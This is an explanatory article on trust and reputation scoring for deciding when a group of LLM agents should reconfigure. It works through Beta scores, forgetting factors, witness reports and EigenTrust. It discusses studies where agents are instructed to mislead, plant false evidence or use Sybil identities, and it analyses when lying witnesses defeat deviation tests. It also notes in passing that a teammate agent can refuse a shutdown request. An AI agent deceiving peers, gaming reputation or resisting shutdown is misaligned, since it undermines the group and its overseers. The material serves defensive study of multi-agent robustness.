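# Using reputation and trust to decide when a multi-agent AI system should reconfigure

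## Trust, reputation and reconfiguration in groups of AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that divide a job and exchange messages while they work on it. In most such systems today, each agent runs on a large language model and has its own instructions and working memory, along with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The group's results depend on its members' abilities and on its structure, meaning who belongs to it, what role each agent has, and which agents can message which others. Reconfiguration means changing this structure.

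The agents' past behaviour can help show whether a group should reconfigure. Trust and reputation models turn this behaviour, and other agents' reports about it, into scores. Researchers first developed these models for file-sharing networks, radio networks and software agents that trade with one another. In a group of language-model agents, a falling score could signal that a member has become unreliable and that a different arrangement would work better. However, scores can be out of date, and an agent with something to gain may supply false reports.

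### Five coding agents and the changes open to them

Suppose an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, assigns coding tasks to five other agents. Agents A and B write new features, C writes tests, D fixes bugs and E reviews the others' work. Commercial tools already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes a lead session that starts other sessions as teammates, assigns them tasks and combines their results. Teammates can have roles such as security reviewer or test runner, and they message each other directly. The lead can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate can refuse with an explanation. Each teammate keeps the model it started with, so a user who wants a stronger model in one role has to start a new teammate.

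Suppose that D's work gets worse. The orchestrator, or the person who runs it, has these options, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Send D fewer tasks, or only easy ones, and give the rest to other agents.
2. Cut a link, so that A, for instance, no longer receives D's patches and builds on them.
3. Change D's role, say from fixing bugs to writing documentation.
4. Replace D with a new agent that takes over its role and its links.
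5. Admit a sixth agent and fit it in beside the existing five.
6. Redraw the whole structure, for example by dropping the orchestrator and having each agent pass its work to the next in a chain.

Sending D fewer tasks is not strictly a reconfiguration, since members, roles and links stay the same. It is on the list because the orchestrator can try it immediately and undo it at the next task. In a group open to outsiders, admitting an agent is not necessarily gentler than replacing one, because it brings in an unknown agent and leaves the existing problem in place.

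Researchers usually represent a group of agents as a graph, with agents as nodes and communication links as edges. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that delete edges, nodes or both. Few systems offer the full range of changes. *Challenges for adaptation in agent societies* (Alberola, Julian and Garcia-Fornes, 2012) compared eight designs that predate language-model agents. Six could change the relationships between agents, but only three could let agents enter or leave. Recent language-model systems are similarly limited. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) found that most of them rewire links or pick a subset of agents for each task. In Ge and Guo's comparison, only their own system, SERO, can add roles, remove roles and keep those changes for later tasks.

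### What the scores measure

Trust is one agent's estimate of how well another will do a given kind of task, so it can differ between kinds of task. Sabater i Mir (2003), in *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, points out that a patient who trusts a doctor's choice of medicine has no reason to trust the same doctor's choice of wine. In the coding group, the orchestrator might trust D highly on small bug fixes and hardly at all on database design. Trust also has to change over time. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which proposes a reputation scheme for language-model agents, notes that their reliability varies with the setting and fluctuates because of fabricated answers and tool errors.

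Reputation is an estimate of an agent's reliability built from the experience of several others. Debnath (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, similarly bases trust on an individual's judgement and reputation on an opinion shared by a group. Some systems show every user the same reputation value. For example, eBay's early system, as Sabater i Mir describes it, added up ratings of plus one, zero or minus one over six months. In other models each agent calculates its own value, so agents A and E can hold different views of agent D even after hearing the same reports.

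These estimates draw on first-hand evidence and witness reports. First-hand evidence consists of outcomes that the judging agent observed or checked itself, as when the orchestrator runs the test suite on D's patch and sees it pass. A witness report is one agent's account of its experience with another, as when E tells the orchestrator that D's last three patches needed rewriting. Sabater i Mir calls direct experience the most reliable source. He says witness information is usually the most abundant but much harder to use, since witnesses may hide or distort what they know. Buchegger and Le Boudec, in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, warn of both false accusations and false praise, but they object to relying only on one's own observations because that discards usable information.

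Witness reports can also mislead when nobody can tell how many of the witnesses are independent. A Sybil is one of several identities that a single party secretly controls. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that Sybils can be used to amplify one participant's influence and to escape punishment. The risk is small among five sessions that one programmer started on one laptop, but it grows once the group admits outside agents, because three glowing references for a newcomer may all come from its owner.

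### Where the models came from

Stephen Marsh proposed one of the earliest computational models of trust in 1994, using only an agent's direct dealings with others. Most of the models that people still adapt came from three fields over the next decade or so. The first was peer-to-peer file sharing, where users download from one another's computers. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* gave every peer a single trust value based on its upload history, to reduce downloads of fake files. The second was mobile radio networks in which devices relay each other's messages without fixed infrastructure. Buchegger and Le Boudec explain in *Self-Policing Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks by Reputation Systems* that a device may fail to relay messages because it is selfish, malicious or faulty. Their earlier report, *A Robust Reputation System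 for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, applied reputation scores to CONFIDANT, a protocol that detects and isolates such devices. The third field was open multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners meet and trade. *Σ-Mem* (2026) traces the development of trust models in this field through REGRET (2001), which drew on social relations between agents, FIRE (2004), which combined several sources of trust, and TRAVOS (2006), which estimated probabilities from track records.

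The theory came before useful agents. According to Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, web agents remained largely in research prototypes and closed systems until language models made them capable enough to be useful. In 2025 researchers began applying the old scoring methods to these newer agents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, took their method from Buchegger and Le Boudec's work on radio networks, while Zhang and colleagues adapted EigenTrust to agents that work on several topics. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applied the beta reputation system, a statistical rule for turning feedback into a trust score, to language models that negotiate with each other repeatedly.

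In groups of AI agents, first-hand evidence about another agent is often a judgement, which can be wrong. The evidence is clearer in file-sharing and radio networks, where a downloaded file is either the one the user asked for or a fake, and a device either forwards a message or drops it. Zhang and colleagues contrast the search for a known file with a request to analyse a dataset, write a report and draw the figures. No simple check settles whether an agent did that well. Li and colleagues have each agent run a "watchdog", which can be another language model, to read another agent's output and record a one or a zero. Coding is one of the easier kinds of work to judge because tests exist, though tests have bugs too.

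### Keeping the structure or changing it

After every task, the group either keeps its present structure or makes one of the changes on the list. One possible error is a false removal, which means removing or demoting an agent that was performing well. The opposite error is acting too late, which is measured by the detection delay, the number of tasks between an agent's decline and the group's response.

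A rule that replaces fewer sound agents tends to keep declining agents for longer. Suppose that a sound agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, a declining agent succeeds on 50%, and each outcome is independent of the last. If the orchestrator replaces an agent at its first failure, it removes a declining agent after two tasks on average and a sound agent after ten. If it waits for three failures in a row, a declining agent stays for 14 tasks on average and a sound agent for about 1,100.

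The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Acting too late lets tasks fail and spoils any work that other agents have built on them. Removing an agent by mistake loses the experience in its working memory, and its successor may be worse. It can also leave a needed role unfilled. Ge and Guo warn that systems which edit their own roles without constraints may delete useful ones, and SERO blocks any edit that would remove the last role able to handle a required kind of task. An agent that spends computing time reviewing its links also has less left for its tasks, which is why Kota, Gibbins and Jennings (2012), in *Decentralised Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organisations*, treat "whether to adapt" as a problem in its own right.

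Most reputation models do not address this choice because researchers built them to help an agent pick a partner for one task. Sabater i Mir describes them as a way to find trustworthy exchange partners and an incentive to honour contracts. *Reputation Systems for Self-Organized Networks*, by Buchegger, Mundinger and Le Boudec, says they help in deciding whom to cooperate with and whom to avoid. An agent that picks a bad partner in a market can pick another next time, but replacing a member of a working team affects everyone who depended on it, and a partner-selection score does not estimate that disruption. CONFIDANT comes closer because isolating a device changes the network around it.

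Most work on reorganisation deals with lasting changes to a group, but it relies on performance data and assumes that the data are honest. Kota and colleagues let pairs of agents form or dissolve links based on their past interactions. In their example, a university computer that keeps fetching map data through an intermediary learns to contact the source directly. They explicitly assume that their agents cooperate, which is reasonable when one university owns all the machines. Among language-model systems, *Graph-GRPO* (2026) reports that methods for learning a group's links mostly train on a reward for right or wrong answers, and SERO keeps an edit only if the task score improves. Older work on reputation did address lying. Sabater i Mir sorted reputation models by whether they ignored cheating, allowed for witnesses who hide or slant information without lying, or had specific defences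 against liars.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much accuracy a group of agents can lose when its design assumes they are honest. They ran groups of five agents on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then instructed some of the agents to give misleading reasoning. GPTSwarm, AFlow and G-Designer, which use practice questions to settle the group's structure in advance, scored between 83.7% and 86.3% with five honest agents. With three misleading agents, they scored between 15.0% and 23.5%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The researchers' own system, RAPS, fell only from 88.2% to 83.0%, but dropped to 33.3% without its reputation component. The experiment covers one benchmark and a crude form of sabotage. Because RAPS steers messages away from distrusted agents without replacing them, the result supports using reputation to cut links more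 directly than using it to change members.

### Agent D

The orchestrator has checked all of D's work itself, by running the tests, so its evidence is first-hand. D succeeded on 18 of its first 20 tasks, the twentieth among them. Its next six went as follows:

| Task | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | fail | fail | succeed | fail | succeed | fail |

D has succeeded on 20 of 26 tasks (77%), but its success rate fell from 90% on the first 20 to 33% on the last six. Both simple rules from the calculation above handle D badly. Replacing an agent at its first failure would have removed D while it was still performing well, and waiting for three failures in a row would leave D in place today, since it has never had more than two in a row.

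The orchestrator also can't tell from the outcomes what caused them. D may have gotten worse, perhaps because its working memory has filled with misleading notes from earlier tasks, or the recent bugs may have been harder. C may have written a faulty test that rejects correct fixes, or A may be sending D broken code. In either of those last two cases, a replacement would fail in the same way. The available replacement is a new agent with no record. Before assigning task 27, the orchestrator has to decide whether to replace D.

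## Scoring an agent from its own record

Before the orchestrator can compare D with a replacement, it has to estimate from D's 26 results how likely D is to complete task 27. The plain success rate of 77% has two weaknesses. It gives the first task as much weight as the last, and it would give a new agent 100% after a single success.

### What counts as an outcome

Every score depends on a verdict about each task, which can come from a program, a person or another model. A program's verdict is the most dependable where one is available. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) covers only tasks that software can check, such as payments and file operations, and leaves out summarising, writing and translation. It points out that a checked result is worth the same whoever passes it on. But a program checks only what somebody wrote a check for, so D's patch can pass every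 test and still be slow, insecure or unreadable.

People can judge such work, but they are slow and don't always answer. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, warn that many users never leave feedback and that negative feedback is especially hard to get. A second language model can grade everything, but it may miss the same mistakes as the agent it grades. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade models' explanations of team failures, then repeated the grading with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, so the ranking depended little on which judge was used, but all three could still miss the same mistakes. Sometimes no verdict is available. *Σ-Mem* keeps a reliability record for each agent partly because the central model can't verify every reply it receives.

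Jøsang and Ismail let the verdict on a task be part success and part failure, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks the page layout might count as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. They also give important tasks more weight, which stops a run of trivial jobs from dominating the score. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score agents on both quality and punctuality, deducting part of an agent's mark as it uses up the time before the deadline.

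### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail based their score on the beta distribution, a family of curves that can describe what an observer believes about an unknown probability. Here the unknown is p, D's chance of succeeding at a task. The height of the curve Beta(α, β) at each value of p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

With no evidence, the orchestrator can start from Beta(1, 1), which is flat, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This starting belief is the prior. Under Bayes' rule, the orchestrator then multiplies the curve by the probability of each result it sees, which is p for a success and 1 − p for a failure. So each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. After s successes and f failures the curve is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), and the score is its mean:

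score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

After 20 tasks, D had 18 successes and 2 failures, for a score of 19/22, or 0.864. After 26 tasks, it has 20 successes and 6 failures, for a score of 21/28, or 0.75.

An agent with two successes in two tasks would also score 0.75, on far less evidence. The total count, α + β, separates the two cases: it is 28 for D and 4 for the other agent. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, a method for choosing which agent should do a subtask, turns the counts into a variance:

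variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is a rough margin of error. It is 0.08 for D and 0.19 for the agent with two results.

Ordinary code can do this arithmetic for the language model. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the model only counts events in the public transcript, and code computes the score. If the model's count is still invalid after one request for a correction, the code keeps the old evidence.

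Some systems use a moving average instead. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a market in which an agent's new score is nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the latest result. If D stood at 0.9 after task 20, this rule would put it at 0.64 now. The rule is simple and reacts quickly, but the average doesn't show how many results it includes, so a score of 0.64 after six tasks looks the same as one after 600. The simulation shows agents the raw number of trades alongside the score.

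### Forgetting old results

The Beta score assumes that D's chance of success never changes. If D got worse after task 20, its first 20 results no longer reflect how well it performs. To correct for this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, λ, each time a new result comes in. With λ at 0.9, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and one from ten tasks earlier about 0.35.

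Suppose the orchestrator applies a single discount to D's record, multiplying the counts up to task 20, including the prior, by a quarter. The 19 successes and 3 failures become 4.75 and 0.75. Adding the two successes and four failures since then gives 6.75 and 4.75, for a score of 0.587. If D has declined, this is a better guide to task 27 than the undiscounted score of 0.75. But the new score is less certain, because the total count falls from 28 to 11.5 and the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.14. If the last six bugs were simply harder and D is still sound, the orchestrator has discarded good evidence about it.

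Forgetting also limits how certain the orchestrator can become. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone proved in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (2009) that, for factors of at least one half, the total count can't exceed 2 + 1/(1 − λ). At 0.9 the limit is 12, which is the prior plus ten tasks' worth of evidence, however long the record. A flawless agent therefore can't score above 11/12, or 0.917. An agent with a constant 90% success rate will have an average score of 0.83, and chance will typically move its score by about 0.06 in either direction.

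Choosing the factor is mostly guesswork. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggested 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of tasks over which an agent's behaviour stays constant, but ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that no one has said how to estimate m. They analysed an agent that switches between four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. Forgetting made the predictions worse when the agent was more likely to switch than to stay in the same state at each task, because recent results were a poor guide to the next one. Forgetting was useless for an agent that never switched. It helped when the agent stayed in one state for a while and then changed, but even then the accuracy depended heavily on the factor. A language-model agent whose working memory goes bad probably fits that last pattern, which is a reason to use some forgetting in D's case.

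An idle agent has no recent successes or failures to score. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks α and β together over time, which keeps the score the same but increases its uncertainty. The basic moving average in *MiniRep* (2026), a study of reputation in debates between agents, only carries the old score forward.

### When only the team's result is visible

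The orchestrator could judge D separately because it ran the tests on D's own patches. Often, though, it will see only whether a feature built by several agents works. It could score every member by the team's result, but the scores of agents that always work together would then rise and fall together.

Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, used disagreements between agents to partly distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones. They simulated a ring of 50 agents, each of which had to report yes-or-no facts about its surroundings. An agent could observe some facts itself, with errors, and ask others about the rest. Afterwards it learned what fraction of its report was right, but not which parts. If two facts out of three were right, then for each fact the agent records two-thirds of a success and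 one-third of a failure for everyone who gave the answer it used, and the reverse for anyone who gave the opposite answer.

This credit is often wrong on a single task, but the errors partly cancel out over many tasks. Agents that could see only one of their three facts scored about 67% alone and about 95% once they could consult the neighbours on either side. Adding more connections lowered accuracy because the extra opinions made the contributions harder to tell apart. Accuracy also fell sharply when agents passed on their revised opinions rather than their original observations, because each agent was then trying to learn the reliability of opinions that kept changing. All the agents in the simulation were honest.

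Shared credit also inflates weak members' scores. Suppose a feature has three parts, the team's score is the share of parts that work, and the other two parts each work 90% of the time. A member whose part never works still gets 0.6 of a success on average, against 0.93 for a member whose part always works. The gap shrinks as the number of parts grows. The coding group also offers few disagreements to learn from, because A writes a feature and C writes its tests, so neither produces a rival version of the other's work. The orchestrator would have to vary who works with whom before the members' scores could diverge.

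It could instead read the log of a failed task and work out which agent was at fault, which researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds a strict test, under which failure has become inevitable only if every feasible way of continuing from that step also fails. The agent that acted at that step is responsible. If A's broken code had already made the patch certain to fail, D is not to blame.

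Language models are not yet good at identifying which agent caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed team tasks. A model that screened the logs directly named the right agent in 53% of cases on the hand-crafted part of the benchmark and 42% on the algorithm-generated part. It found the right step in only 19% and 29% of cases, respectively. A reputation score needs only the agent, but at these rates an orchestrator would enter about half of all failures on the wrong record. *DCFA* (2026) adds that methods that rely on a model's own reasoning get worse as logs get longer. It looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. Based on that definition, a slower but more direct check would be to replace D's work with a known good version, run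 the rest again, and see whether the feature works.

In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes a solution and the other agents rate it. Over several rounds, these ratings form a layered network. An agent's score for a round is the weighted sum of the ratings it received, where a rater with reputation r has a weight proportional to e^r. Because reputations run from 0 to 1, the most trusted rater counts at most about 2.7 times as much as the least trusted, so three raters with low reputations can outvote one with a high reputation.

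The round's score then changes the agent's reputation, which starts at 0.5. A score above a set threshold raises it by 0.1 × score × (1 − reputation). Below the threshold, the formula as printed lowers it by 0.1 × score × reputation. Lou and colleagues can't have intended this, because they write that lower scores should bring larger falls, but under this formula a score of zero leaves reputation unchanged. Anyone who adapts the method should replace that term.

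They tested DRF on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on logic puzzles. Every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with a prompt that set its ability to low, medium or high. From a pool of 6, 12 or 18 agents, DRF chose three for each programming problem and five for each puzzle. The closest competitor was DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also grade one another. Lou and colleagues say DyLAN can't exclude weak agents from later rounds.

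| Percentage correct | 6 agents | 12 agents | 18 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, DRF | 84.3 | 86.5 | 92.9 |
| Programming, DyLAN | 80.2 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Logic puzzles, DRF | 64.6 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Logic puzzles, DyLAN | 62.5 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

DRF led by 1.5 to 4.6 points. In a separate run of 30 programming problems, the reputations of high-ability agents rose, those of low-ability agents fell, and those in the middle showed no steady trend. These results suggest that tracking which agents did badly helps when choosing from a mixed pool. But Lou and colleagues prompted the low-ability agents to be mostly incorrect, which makes them easy to spot. Their published rating prompt has no ability setting, so a bad solver may still have been a good rater. An agent like D, whose work is declining for unknown reasons, is a harder case.

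### Separate scores for separate skills

If D's last six bugs were harder than its first 20, its drop from 18 out of 20 to 2 out of 6 may not mean that D got worse. To account for this, Qiao keeps a separate Beta score for each combination of skill and context, where context covers how difficult a subtask is, whether it depends on other subtasks and whether it needs tools. In Qiao's test on 200 programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% and 90% on the short problems, but 38% and 57% on the longer ones. A single coding score would partly hide the gap on longer problems.

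Choosing agents by these finer scores improved results on two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tools, a team of GPT-4o agents answered 44.2% correctly, compared with 38.1% using one score per skill. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the share resolved rose from 22.3% to 31.4%. Qiao's method also lowers an agent's score when there is little evidence about it, so the finer contexts may not account for the whole gain. The GAIA test used the benchmark's own difficulty levels, which an orchestrator in real use would have to estimate.

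Splitting a record leaves little evidence in each part. Xia and Wang's answer is to borrow results from related skills. Their estimate of an agent's ability at skill k is a weighted average over all its skills, k′:

estimate(k) = Σ W(k, k′) × n(k′) × o(k′) / Σ W(k, k′) × n(k′)

Here n(k′) is the number of tasks the agent has done in skill k′, o(k′) is its average result on them, and W(k, k′) is how much each of those results counts towards skill k. A result in skill k itself counts fully, and a result in an unrelated skill doesn't count. A result in a related skill has weight β, the coupling strength (a different quantity from the β of the Beta curve). If β is zero, the score for each skill uses only results in that skill. Setting every weight to one gives a single overall score.

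Suppose that, besides its 26 bug fixes, D had tried two database changes and failed both. Its score on database work alone is zero, and its overall average is 20 out of 28, or 0.71. With a coupling strength of 0.1, the 26 bug fixes count as 2.6 tasks and their 20 successes as 2. Adding the two failed database changes gives 2 successes in 4.6 tasks, an estimate of 0.43, which is well below the overall average but above zero.

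In Xia and Wang's simulation of 12 agents and four skills, borrowing between skills helped when agents differed from one another, each had few results per skill, and those who were good at one skill tended to be good at the related one. With one result per skill and widely differing agents, the chosen agent fell short of the best available by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.176 without borrowing. A coupling strength of 0.1 gave nearly all of the benefit. One overall score was enough when agents were alike, and separate scores for each skill were enough when records were long. Borrowing between unrelated skills was slightly harmful, which Xia and Wang avoided by setting each weight from the correlation they measured between skills. Borrowing also lets an attacker raise its score at one skill by doing well at an easier one.

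They then looked for the same benefit in published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The 14 agents, each a different combination of language model and control program, attempted the same 168 tasks. The best single agent averaged 0.743. Picking the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784, and picking the best for each task, which no orchestrator could do in advance, would have raised it to 0.933. Different agents came first on phone, payment and music tasks. On a harder set of 380 tasks, picking the best agent for each app added only 0.010.

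Even the gain of 0.041 is probably too high. Xia and Wang chose the best agents and scored them on the same results, so choosing by app could never show a loss, and some of the chosen agents were just lucky. They attribute the drop on the harder set to stronger correlation between skills. Luck would produce a similar drop, because it inflates the gain less when there are more results, and the harder set had about 48 per agent and app, compared with 24 in the main set. When Xia and Wang divided the main set by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 results in each cell, the gains rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. A fair test would choose agents on one half of the tasks and score them on the other. The AppWorld comparison also involved no borrowing, so the evidence that borrowing helps comes only from the simulation.

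### Agents with no record

The agent that might replace D has no results, so its score depends on what the orchestrator assumes. A flat prior gives it 0.5, which is neutral in isolation but puts the new agent at a disadvantage in a group whose members usually succeed. D scores higher both without discounting (0.75) and with it (0.587), so an orchestrator that chose the higher score would keep D.

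*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a different prior in its simulated labour market: each new entrant starts at the community's base rate for that type of task, and its own results gradually outweigh that rate. If agents in the coding group typically succeed on 85% of bug fixes, the replacement starts at 0.85 and scores higher than D on either calculation. This is reasonable when the newcomer runs on the same model and instructions as the agents behind the average, but much less so when it is a stranger's agent.

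The market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* starts every agent at the maximum score of 1.0. A newcomer therefore outranks any agent with a recent failure, and an agent with a bad record can gain by returning under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models what such an agent gives up. The agent loses both its old score and the length of its record, so it loses more by switching in a system that rewards long records.

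A newcomer can also describe its own abilities. Qi and colleagues let agents declare their skills when they register and then adjust the figures as results come in. Qiao does something similar but gives the claim little weight. Suppose an agent claims a 95% success rate and then succeeds on five of its first ten tasks. The agent's score is 0.575 if the claim counts as much as two task results, and 0.8 if it counts as much as 20.

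The treatment of uncertainty matters as much as the starting score. Qiao subtracts half a standard deviation from every agent's score, which lowers D from 0.75 to 0.71 and a newcomer with a flat prior from 0.5 to 0.36. This protects the group from untested agents, but it can keep those agents from getting the work that would test them. Lou and colleagues instead add a bonus for agents the group has seldom chosen. *Deliberative Curation* restricts newcomers to low-stakes topics until they earn the right to review others' work. The orchestrator could likewise give the replacement a few minor bugs to fix while D stays in its role. If the replacement started with a flat prior, three successes in a row would raise its score to 0.8.

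## Adding what other agents report

The orchestrator has 26 results of its own for D, but most pairs of agents in a large group have rarely or never worked together, because five agents form only ten pairs while 100 agents form 4,950. The orchestrator has no results for the agent that might replace D, though another team may have used that agent for months. Witness reports let the orchestrator use that team's experience instead of gathering its own.

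Reports from other agents can also reveal a bad agent sooner. Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated a network of 50 radio devices and measured how long the honest devices took to identify all the misbehaving ones. Devices that gave a small weight to each other's reports were much faster than devices that relied only on their own observations.

One false report can spread through honest agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that had to combine evidence held by different members to establish facts. One deceiver with a key piece of evidence did serious damage, and honest agents could keep repeating the false evidence after the deceiver had left. The paper recommends keeping first-hand evidence separate from relayed reports. Buchegger and Le Boudec's agents do this by sharing only their first-hand records, not their overall scores. Otherwise, if A and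 C both passed on a complaint they had heard from E, the orchestrator would count one complaint as three.

### Testing a report before using it

In Buchegger and Le Boudec's method, an agent compares each report with what it already believes and, if the two are close enough, adds the report with reduced weight. Li and colleagues use a version of this method in RAPS. Each agent keeps three Beta scores for every agent it deals with. One uses only first-hand results, and another also includes other agents' reports. The third, a witness score, estimates how reliable that agent's own reports are, and is kept separate because an agent can do good work and still lie about others.

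Suppose that A wants to update its overall score for D. It asks a few agents that have recently worked with D for their counts of successes and failures. For each reply, it calculates

gap = |witness's mean − A's mean| / √(witness's variance + A's variance)

The report passes this deviation test if the gap is below a chosen limit, δ. The original version used only the difference between the means. Dividing that difference by the uncertainty allows a larger difference when a report is based on few tasks. A pass counts as a success on the witness's own record, and a fail as a failure.

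A uses the report if it passes, or if the witness's score is already high enough for A to trust it. A then multiplies the witness's α and β by a small weight, w, and adds the results to its own α and β. Anyone who implements RAPS should first check how test outcomes are coded, because Li and colleagues' formulas count a failed test as 1 but then treat witnesses with high averages as trustworthy. The calculations below count success as 1.

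The test can reject a true report that an agent has suddenly got worse. Suppose A saw D's first 20 results and then moved to other work, so A's score for D is still 0.864. E reviewed D's next six results, two successes and four failures, which give Beta(3, 5) and a mean of 0.375. The gap is 0.489 / 0.177, or 2.8, so A rejects the report if δ is 2. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the rejection also lowers E's witness score from a neutral 0.5 to 0.32, although E told the truth.

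Buchegger and Le Boudec recognised that the first witness to any misbehaviour is bound to disagree with everyone else, so their only penalty for a low witness score is to give the agent's reports less influence. E's report still has little or no effect on D's score. Even if A trusted E enough to skip the test, a weight of 0.1 (the value in the radio simulation) would lower D's score only from 0.864 to 0.846. Had A seen the six results itself, the score would have fallen to 0.75. In a group that can check work, it is better to investigate a rejected report. The orchestrator could rerun the tests on D's latest patches, which takes few resources and doesn't depend on E's honesty.

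The merging rule also counts the same results again whenever a witness repeats a report, because it adds the witness's whole record each time. If E sent the same record ten times and A accepted it each time, D's score would drop to 0.733 before any forgetting. Witnesses could avoid this by sending only the results since their last report.

Li and colleagues turned RAPS's whole reputation component on or off in their experiments, including the first-hand checks, so its accuracy under attack is not evidence that witness reports in particular help. Their published pseudocode also updates scores from the first-hand checks alone.

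### How much lying the test can withstand

Mundinger and Le Boudec (2007), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, worked out when the deviation test fails. In their model, an honest agent is estimating another agent's success rate, whose true value is θ. A share q of its observations are reports from a liar, who always reports failure, and the rest are first-hand. The honest agent accepts a report of failure only when its current score is no higher than a limit, d. Each accepted report has weight ω. The lies have no lasting effect as long as q is below

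(θ − d) / (θ − d + ωd)

Below this threshold, the score settles at the true rate, where the lies fail the test. Above it, the score can also settle at a false, lower value, where the lies pass the test and keep it low. With a true rate of 0.8, a limit of 0.4 and full weight for reports, the threshold is reached when half of all observations are lies. When Mundinger and Le Boudec simulated this case with 80% lies, the score moved back and forth between about 0.8 and 0.16. It could leave the false value because the agent gradually forgot old evidence. Giving reports a weight of 0.1 would raise the threshold to 91%, but the agent would learn less from honest witnesses.

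The formula covers one honest agent and one liar. Simulations with ten honest agents produced the same two resting values, but the threshold appeared to depend on other factors too. The test does not protect an agent whose true success rate is at or below the limit, because false reports of failure always pass. The analysis also does not cover liars who exaggerate only slightly. Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that such lies do little harm, because a report that passes the test is already close to what the observer believes.

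That defence works only if the observer has some evidence of its own. With a flat prior, the orchestrator's mean for the possible replacement is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.29. The gap can then be at most 1.73, so with δ at 2 every report passes, including one from the new agent's owner.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues developed for file sharing, can score an agent that the observer doesn't know. It starts with pre-trusted agents, which the group trusts for reasons outside the scoring system, and passes trust from each agent to the agents it trusts.

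Each agent first subtracts its bad experiences with another agent from its good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides these net counts by their total, so that the trust it gives adds up to one. This normalisation stops a malicious agent from giving its friends unlimited trust. For example, if A has had 19 good results and one bad one from B, and four good and two bad from D, the net counts are 18 and 2, so A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to D. B has worked only with A and gives A all its trust. D has rated nobody, so EigenTrust divides its trust equally between the pre-trusted agents, here A and B.

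The scores then come from repeating one calculation:

new score of j = (1 − a) × Σ (score of i × share of i's trust given to j) + a × p(j)

The sum runs over all agents i. The pre-trusted share, p(j), is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for D. The restart weight, a, is the fraction of all trust that returns to the pre-trusted agents in each round. Kamvar and colleagues compare the process to a walk through the network in which the walker usually moves to an agent that the current one trusts, but with probability a jumps back to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent. Without the jumps, a walker that entered a ring of colluding agents who trusted only each other would never leave.

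With a at 0.2, the three scores must satisfy

A = 0.8 × (B + 0.5 × D) + 0.1

B = 0.8 × (0.9 × A + 0.5 × D) + 0.1

D = 0.8 × 0.1 × A

The scores start at 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for D. After the first round they are 0.5, 0.46 and 0.04, and they eventually settle at 0.491, 0.469 and 0.039. Even in a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stopped changing noticeably in fewer than ten rounds.

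EigenTrust assumes that agents who do good work also give honest ratings, so it gives more weight to the opinions of agents with high scores. Buchegger and Le Boudec rejected this assumption and gave agents a separate score as witnesses.

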